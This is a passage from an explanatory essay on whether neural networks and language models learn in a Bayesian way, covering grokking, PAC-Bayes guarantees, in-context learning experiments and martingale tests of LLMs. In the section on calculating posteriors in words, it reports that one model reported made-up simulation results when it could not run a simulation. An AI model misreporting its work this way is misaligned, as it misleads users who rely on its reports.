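A single θ would work in principle, but the margin would be small. If θ is one turn divided by 113, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.998. Adding a second set of rotations, with θ equal to 40 turns divided by 113, makes the gap between the right answer and the best wrong answer about 57 times as large, because few wrong answers are close to the right one on both circles. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such frequencies. They confirmed their account by examining the network's weights and internal activity, and by testing the effect of removing particular frequencies.

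Knowing the mechanism let the researchers measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. They divided training into three phases. In the first, the network memorizes the examples. In the second, the rotation mechanism gradually grows stronger. In the third, the network loses the components that stored the memorized answers. The parts that compute the general rule are already present before test performance jumps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains that the jump comes during the third phase because the memorized answers had been interfering with the rule.

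The rule appears suddenly in the network's answers but develops gradually inside the network, so it is hard to say when the network first represented the hypothesis. Throughout the second phase, it contained much of the right method but still gave wrong answers for most unseen pairs. A Bayesian hypothesis is either in the hypothesis space or not, and it makes definite predictions from the start, so the Bayesian account has no equivalent of a half-built rule.

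Grokking is the best support for the advocate's remark, because the network trains on the same examples before and after it generalizes. An ideal Bayesian would update on them once and have no reason to change its beliefs during later passes. The network's improvement must come from further computation, which the assumption of logical omniscience leaves out.

A defender of the Bayesian account can reply that a sampling algorithm may also take thousands of steps to reach the most probable hypothesis, with no new data. On that view, the network is just slowly approaching a posterior in which the rule was the most probable hypothesis all along. The experiments by Nanda and colleagues do not rule this out, but they do show that much of what needs explaining is the search, since the posterior alone wouldn't explain why the network memorized first.

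The random starting weights also affect which version of the method the network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a study of two-layer networks, attributes the frequencies to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which parts of the network that happen to start with favorable weights come to dominate during training. If this is right, the beginnings of the network's eventual method were present before training, which then amplified them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also reports that different training settings can lead to different mechanisms. Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every sum but compute it by different methods. These networks hold the same hypothesis if hypotheses are functions, but different ones if hypotheses are methods, and a prior over functions cannot distinguish between them.

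### Guarantees that do not require the truth

None of this shows how far to trust what a trained network has found, especially if the network cannot compute the true function. An *agnostic guarantee* still applies in that case, because it only compares the learner with the best function the network can compute.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 classification rules and 10,000 independent examples. With a probability of at least 95 percent, every rule's observed error rate is within 2.3 percentage points of its true one. If so, the rule with the lowest observed error has a true error at most 4.6 points above that of the best rule. For example, if the best rule has a true error of 20 percent, its observed error is at most 22.3 percent. The chosen rule's observed error is no higher than that, so its true error is at most 24.6 percent.

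A network can compute far too many functions for this simple version to help. Wilson uses one that gives each function its own margin, depending on its prior. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function h in a list that may be infinite satisfies

true error ≤ observed error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of examples. The true function may have a prior of zero, or may not be on the list at all. A learner that picks the function with the lowest total on the right-hand side again has an agnostic guarantee. The rule that succeeded where Bayesian updating failed in Grünwald and Langford's classification problem was of this type.

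One way to apply the formula is to halve the prior for each extra bit in the file needed to store the trained network. Suppose a network makes errors on 2 percent of 50,000 training examples. If it compresses to 1,000 bytes, its true error is at most about 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If it compresses only to a megabyte, the margin is more than 700 percent, so the formula guarantees nothing. Wilson cites an upper bound of 16.6 percent on the error of a network with millions of weights on a standard image test.

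Wilson concludes more broadly from such results that the success of large networks does not require a new theory of generalization. Many researchers had found it mysterious that networks can memorize random labels but still do well on real data. He shows that a polynomial with powers up to 150 can do the same if higher powers carry a larger penalty. It fits a simple pattern with a simple curve and uses the high powers only when it has to. In his view, models can generalize well by combining a very flexible hypothesis space with a mild preference for simple solutions. He does think that feature learning sets networks apart to a large extent, though other methods can also learn features.

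*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind define simplicity for individual models without proving that it leads to good generalization. Classical theory had such a proof, but it defined simplicity for whole classes of models. Wilson's formula does give a guarantee for individual functions, but the guarantee depends on a function's prior probability rather than its simplicity. A complicated function that fits the data gets the same guarantee as a simple one with the same prior. We still need to explain why the functions that networks favor so often fit real data, and that depends on the world as well as on the mathematics.

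The formula also does not explain how training found a function that fits and compresses well. Its guarantee holds whether the network came from gradient descent, random guessing or any other method, and to that extent the formula supports the separation claim. The only restriction is that the prior, including the file format, must not depend on the training examples. Someone who designed the format after seeing the trained network could give that network a one-bit code. The formula would then appear to guarantee excellent performance, even if the network had only memorized its examples.

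## Whether language models select or build hypotheses from a prompt

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but the model can still pick up a rule from its *prompt*, the text it receives. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. For example, if someone types "2 → 5, 3 → 7, 10 → 21, 6 →", a capable model will probably continue with 13, which follows the unstated rule of doubling the number and adding one.

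The model may have selected a rule that it acquired in training, or it may have built the rule from the examples. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out an account of the first kind. They supposed that every training document has a hidden *concept* that shapes what follows what. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Its ideal prediction is then

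P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over the concepts. Training supplies the prior over concepts, and the examples in the prompt are the evidence.

Suppose training has left a model with priors of 0.6 for "add three", 0.3 for "double and add one" and 0.1 for "square and add one". All three rules turn 2 into 5, so a first example of 2 becoming 5 leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the best guess for 6 is still 9. Only "double and add one" turns 3 into 7, so a second example of 3 becoming 7 raises that rule's probability to 1 and changes the prediction for 6 to 13.

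Real prompts differ from ordinary documents. A biography, for example, rarely puts "Albert Einstein was German" right before "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the ideal predictor still gives the best answers if each example carries more information about the concept than the unusual format obscures. The proof assumes that the concept behind the prompt is realizable. If "double and add one" had been missing from training, the predictor could at best have chosen the closest rule from training. On this account, a model should be unable to learn a task from a prompt if the task was absent from training.

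### Regression tasks outside the training set

Testing this requires knowing exactly which tasks the training included. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, therefore trained small transformers from scratch on artificial problems. Each task was a list of eight weights, and the correct output was the weighted sum of eight inputs, plus noise. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples from one task. The researchers drew a limited number of tasks from a normal distribution and trained only on those, with new inputs and noise every time. They then tested the transformers on new tasks from the same distribution.

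They compared the results with two ideal Bayesian predictors. One has a prior only over the training tasks. The other has a normal prior over every possible list of weights, which makes it equivalent to *ridge regression*, a standard method that fits weights to the data while pulling them toward zero.

A version with one input and one weight shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the training tasks had weights of 1 and 3, and the new task has a weight of 1.8. The examples use inputs of 1, 2 and 3 and happen to contain no noise, although both predictors allow for noise with a variance of 0.25. Their average estimates of the weight are:

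| Examples seen | Prior over the training tasks | Normal prior over all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

The first predictor starts close to the truth but moves away from it, because updating makes it almost certain of the nearer training task. Ridge regression approaches 1.8.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the predictor limited to those tasks and did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, their predictions approached those of ridge regression much sooner than the limited predictor's did. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more examples of the same tasks made a transformer's predictions more like the limited predictor's. Above it, further training made them more like those of ridge regression, even though the limited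 predictor would have had a lower training loss. With 32,768 tasks, a transformer did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks.

The transformers' success on new tasks does not seem to come from too little training on the old ones. Each of the 32,768 training tasks had come up about 3,900 times, and in a smaller model, which had a lower threshold, four times as much training did not move the threshold. To test whether the transformers remembered the tasks only roughly, the researchers blurred the limited predictor's prior by replacing each training task with a small cloud of similar ones. The transformers still did better than this predictor on new tasks, even when the researchers chose the amount of blur that worked best.

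### Non-Bayesian, or Bayesian with a broader prior?

Raventós and colleagues called this behavior non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictions for the tasks in the training set. That is correct if the prior covers only those tasks. But ridge regression is itself exact Bayesian inference, with a prior that also covers the new tasks. Under that prior, realizability holds and Bayes' rule would lead us to expect the transformers' success.

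Another result supports this reply against the objection that one can often find some prior that fits a predictor after the fact. When the researchers drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution instead of a normal one, the transformers approached the best predictor for that distribution. Their broad prior therefore seems to have come from the training tasks. The transformers had in effect learned what the tasks had in common, not just the individual tasks.

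Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned this into a theory that makes predictions. They treat training itself as Bayesian updating between two predictors, a memorizing one with a prior over the training tasks and a generalizing one with a prior over the whole distribution they came from. After N steps of training on D tasks, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

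γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the average loss on the training tasks. The second term, written compactly here, penalizes memorizing for its greater complexity, since a memorizer has to store every task. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor, and they set the constants α, β and γ by fitting the theory to some of the trained transformers. Because α is between 0 and 1, evidence builds up more slowly than training time, somewhat as it does in a tempered posterior.

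Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates and favors the generalizing predictor. With a moderate number of tasks, the memorizing predictor later becomes the favored one, so a transformer first learns to solve new tasks and then loses the ability. Earlier researchers had observed this loss and called it *transient generalization*. With more tasks, the penalty is larger and the advantage of memorizing is smaller, so the switch to memorizing takes much longer. If α were 1/2, doubling the penalty and halving the advantage would make it take 16 times as long.

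Wurgaft and colleagues tested the theory on regression, classification and predicting draws from urns of colored balls. With three constants fitted across 11 training runs, the theory predicted the transformers' outputs very well, including in conditions not used for fitting. For regression, the average R² over many variations was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. They also dispute part of the earlier finding, because transformers trained on many tasks in their urn experiments still moved slowly toward memorizing. If that holds generally, the threshold reflects how long memorizing takes to become the dominant method, and a transformer above it has not permanently switched methods.

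The theory predicted new cases, so it is hard to dismiss as a prior chosen to fit the data. But the researchers supplied both predictors, and the theory applies only after enough training for these two to be the main candidates. It describes how training shifts the balance between them, without explaining how a randomly initialized network comes to have either one.

### Feeding a model its own predictions

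Nobody knows the prior of a commercial language model, so researchers need a test that works for any prior. One such test uses *exchangeable* observations, whose order doesn't affect their joint probability, such as repeated tosses of one coin. If a Bayesian adds imaginary tosses to her data, drawing each from her own forecast, her next forecast may go up or down, but on average it must stay the same, which is called the *martingale property*.

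The reasoner at the start of the first example gave equal probability to a fair coin and a quarter coin, so her forecast of heads was 3/8. If she imagines heads, her forecast rises to 5/12, and if she imagines tails, it falls to 7/20. She imagines heads 3/8 of the time, and

3/8 × 5/12 + 5/8 × 7/20 = 3/8

Her average forecast stays the same for any prior, for two reasons. The posteriors she might reach, weighted by how probable she considers each one, average to her present probabilities. And under each hypothesis, every toss has the same chance of heads. If her average forecast changed, she would be learning about the coin from tosses that never happened.

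In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave this test to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. They showed each model 50 coin tosses, had it generate more, and compared the drift with that of a standard Bayesian predictor. Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 tosses. With numbers from a normal distribution, all the models in the main test except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even over short runs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were written descriptions of invented patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

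The long runs are weaker evidence than the short ones because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate when a model keeps adding to its own prompt. If each step had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, 22 percent of 25-step runs and 63 percent of 100-step runs would contain an error. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short runs, and concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

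That conclusion is about Bayesian inference for exchangeable data. A Bayesian who suspects that a coin is wearing down can reasonably forecast a different chance of heads for later tosses. Any program that forecasts one toss at a time fixes a probability for every whole sequence, so its forecasts match those of some Bayesian, though that Bayesian may have strange beliefs about how order matters. The failures show that the models did not treat the data as tosses of one unchanging coin. This still matters in practice, because a model that fills in missing patients one at a time could give different answers depending on which patient it fills in first.

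Passing the test also doesn't guarantee good inference. A model that chose its first answer at random and then repeated it forever would pass, because its average forecast would never change.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on more ordinary questions. They had the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. They acknowledge that a stable average does not prove that the martingale property holds. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a related test for a model's reasoning, which checks whether a model's initial belief predicts which way that belief will change. If it does, something other than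 new evidence is affecting the change.

Small transformers trained on a known prior can do much better. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained one on sequences of ones and zeros from coins of every bias. They then gave it 5 ones and 27 zeros, had it continue the sequence many times, and calculated the share of ones in each completed sequence. The distribution of these shares closely matched the correct posterior for the bias. When the model started from an empty prompt, the distribution matched the prior from training.

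Aswadi and colleagues recommend this method because comparing predictions, as the regression studies did, can miss differences in what a model has inferred. Suppose one example shows that two weights add up to about 1. Under a normal prior, both are probably near 0.5. Under a prior that makes many weights zero, one is probably near 1 and the other near 0. The average predicted difference between the weights is 0 under both priors, but the actual difference is probably near 0 under the first and near 1 or −1 under the second. With the new method, Aswadi and colleagues still found the task-diversity threshold and transient generalization.

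### Calculating a posterior in words

Newer language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call *reasoning*. A model whose immediate predictions don't follow Bayes' rule may still be able to apply the rule in these steps. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with made-up proteins. The prompt listed eight classes of protein, their prior probabilities and the exact probability of each experimental result for each class. The model had to state its posterior after every experiment.

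Without reasoning, all five models tested did poorly. An ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments ended with, on average, over 30 percentage points more probability on the correct class than the models did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the ideal Bayesian's performance. In a harder version of the task, where the likelihoods had no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian's performance.

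These results are about updating, because the correct class was always on the list. Another test used the game Twenty Questions, where any animal could be a hypothesis. The model kept a list of candidates, and after each question it removed some and added others. Filbry and colleagues describe this as a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating. An animal added after the tenth question was judged against all ten answers, just as the doctor counted a fever she had already seen as evidence for typhoid. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B combined its own judgments fairly consistently for up to ten questions. But that measure of consistency doesn't check which animals are on the list, so a model could score well with the right animal missing.

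It is also doubtful whether such a model has one set of probabilities to update. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related future events, such as whether a film's rating would pass different marks. When they put the questions in separate conversations, the answers contradicted one another in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they put them in one conversation, Gemini's answers did so in only 10 percent of cases. The consistency seems to depend on having the earlier answers in the conversation, not on a stable prior in the weights.

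### Has the model generated a hypothesis?

A regression transformer above the threshold can find eight weights that no training task had. These weights are a new hypothesis in the explicit hypothesis space, but the latent space already included them because its normal prior covers all lists of weights. The new tasks were all weighted sums, so the transformer only had to find eight numbers, much as the naturalist's program filled in the details of a third species.

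Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, analyze a method that uses the examples to locate an unseen task among known "anchor" functions, then combines those functions' answers. An unseen task can therefore be solvable if related tasks surround it. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) reports that a transformer learned to generate points along parts of a drawn face, such as its outline and eyes. Given points from a smiling mouth, which was absent from training, it generated new points along the same curve, so it was not simply retrieving a training shape. The result may not require a hypothesis about mouths, though, since a general method for placing new points among nearby ones could also produce it.

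A harder test would be to train a transformer only on straight lines and then give it examples from a parabola. If the transformer found the parabola instead of the best straight line, it would have gone beyond the linearity that all its training tasks shared. The regression experiments did not include such a test.

It is hard to tell whether a task is new to a deployed language model. Raventós and colleagues note that nobody has a clear way to divide a large body of text into tasks or to measure how diverse they are. The rule "double and add one" almost certainly appears many times in the training text. A rule that looks original to the person who wrote the prompt may be a slight variation on thousands of others, so a correct answer by itself is poor evidence that the model built the rule.

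The regression case also bears on the separation claim, because ridge regression generates the hypothesis and updates on the evidence in a single calculation. With one weight, it multiplies each input by its output, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared inputs plus the noise variance. This gives the most probable weight without proposing or scoring any candidates. It works because the prior and the noise are both normal. Twenty Questions has no comparable formula for finding the animal. The model writes down candidates and then judges them, so a reader can see when "otter" joined the list and how its probability changed afterwards, even though the same network does both the proposing and the judging.
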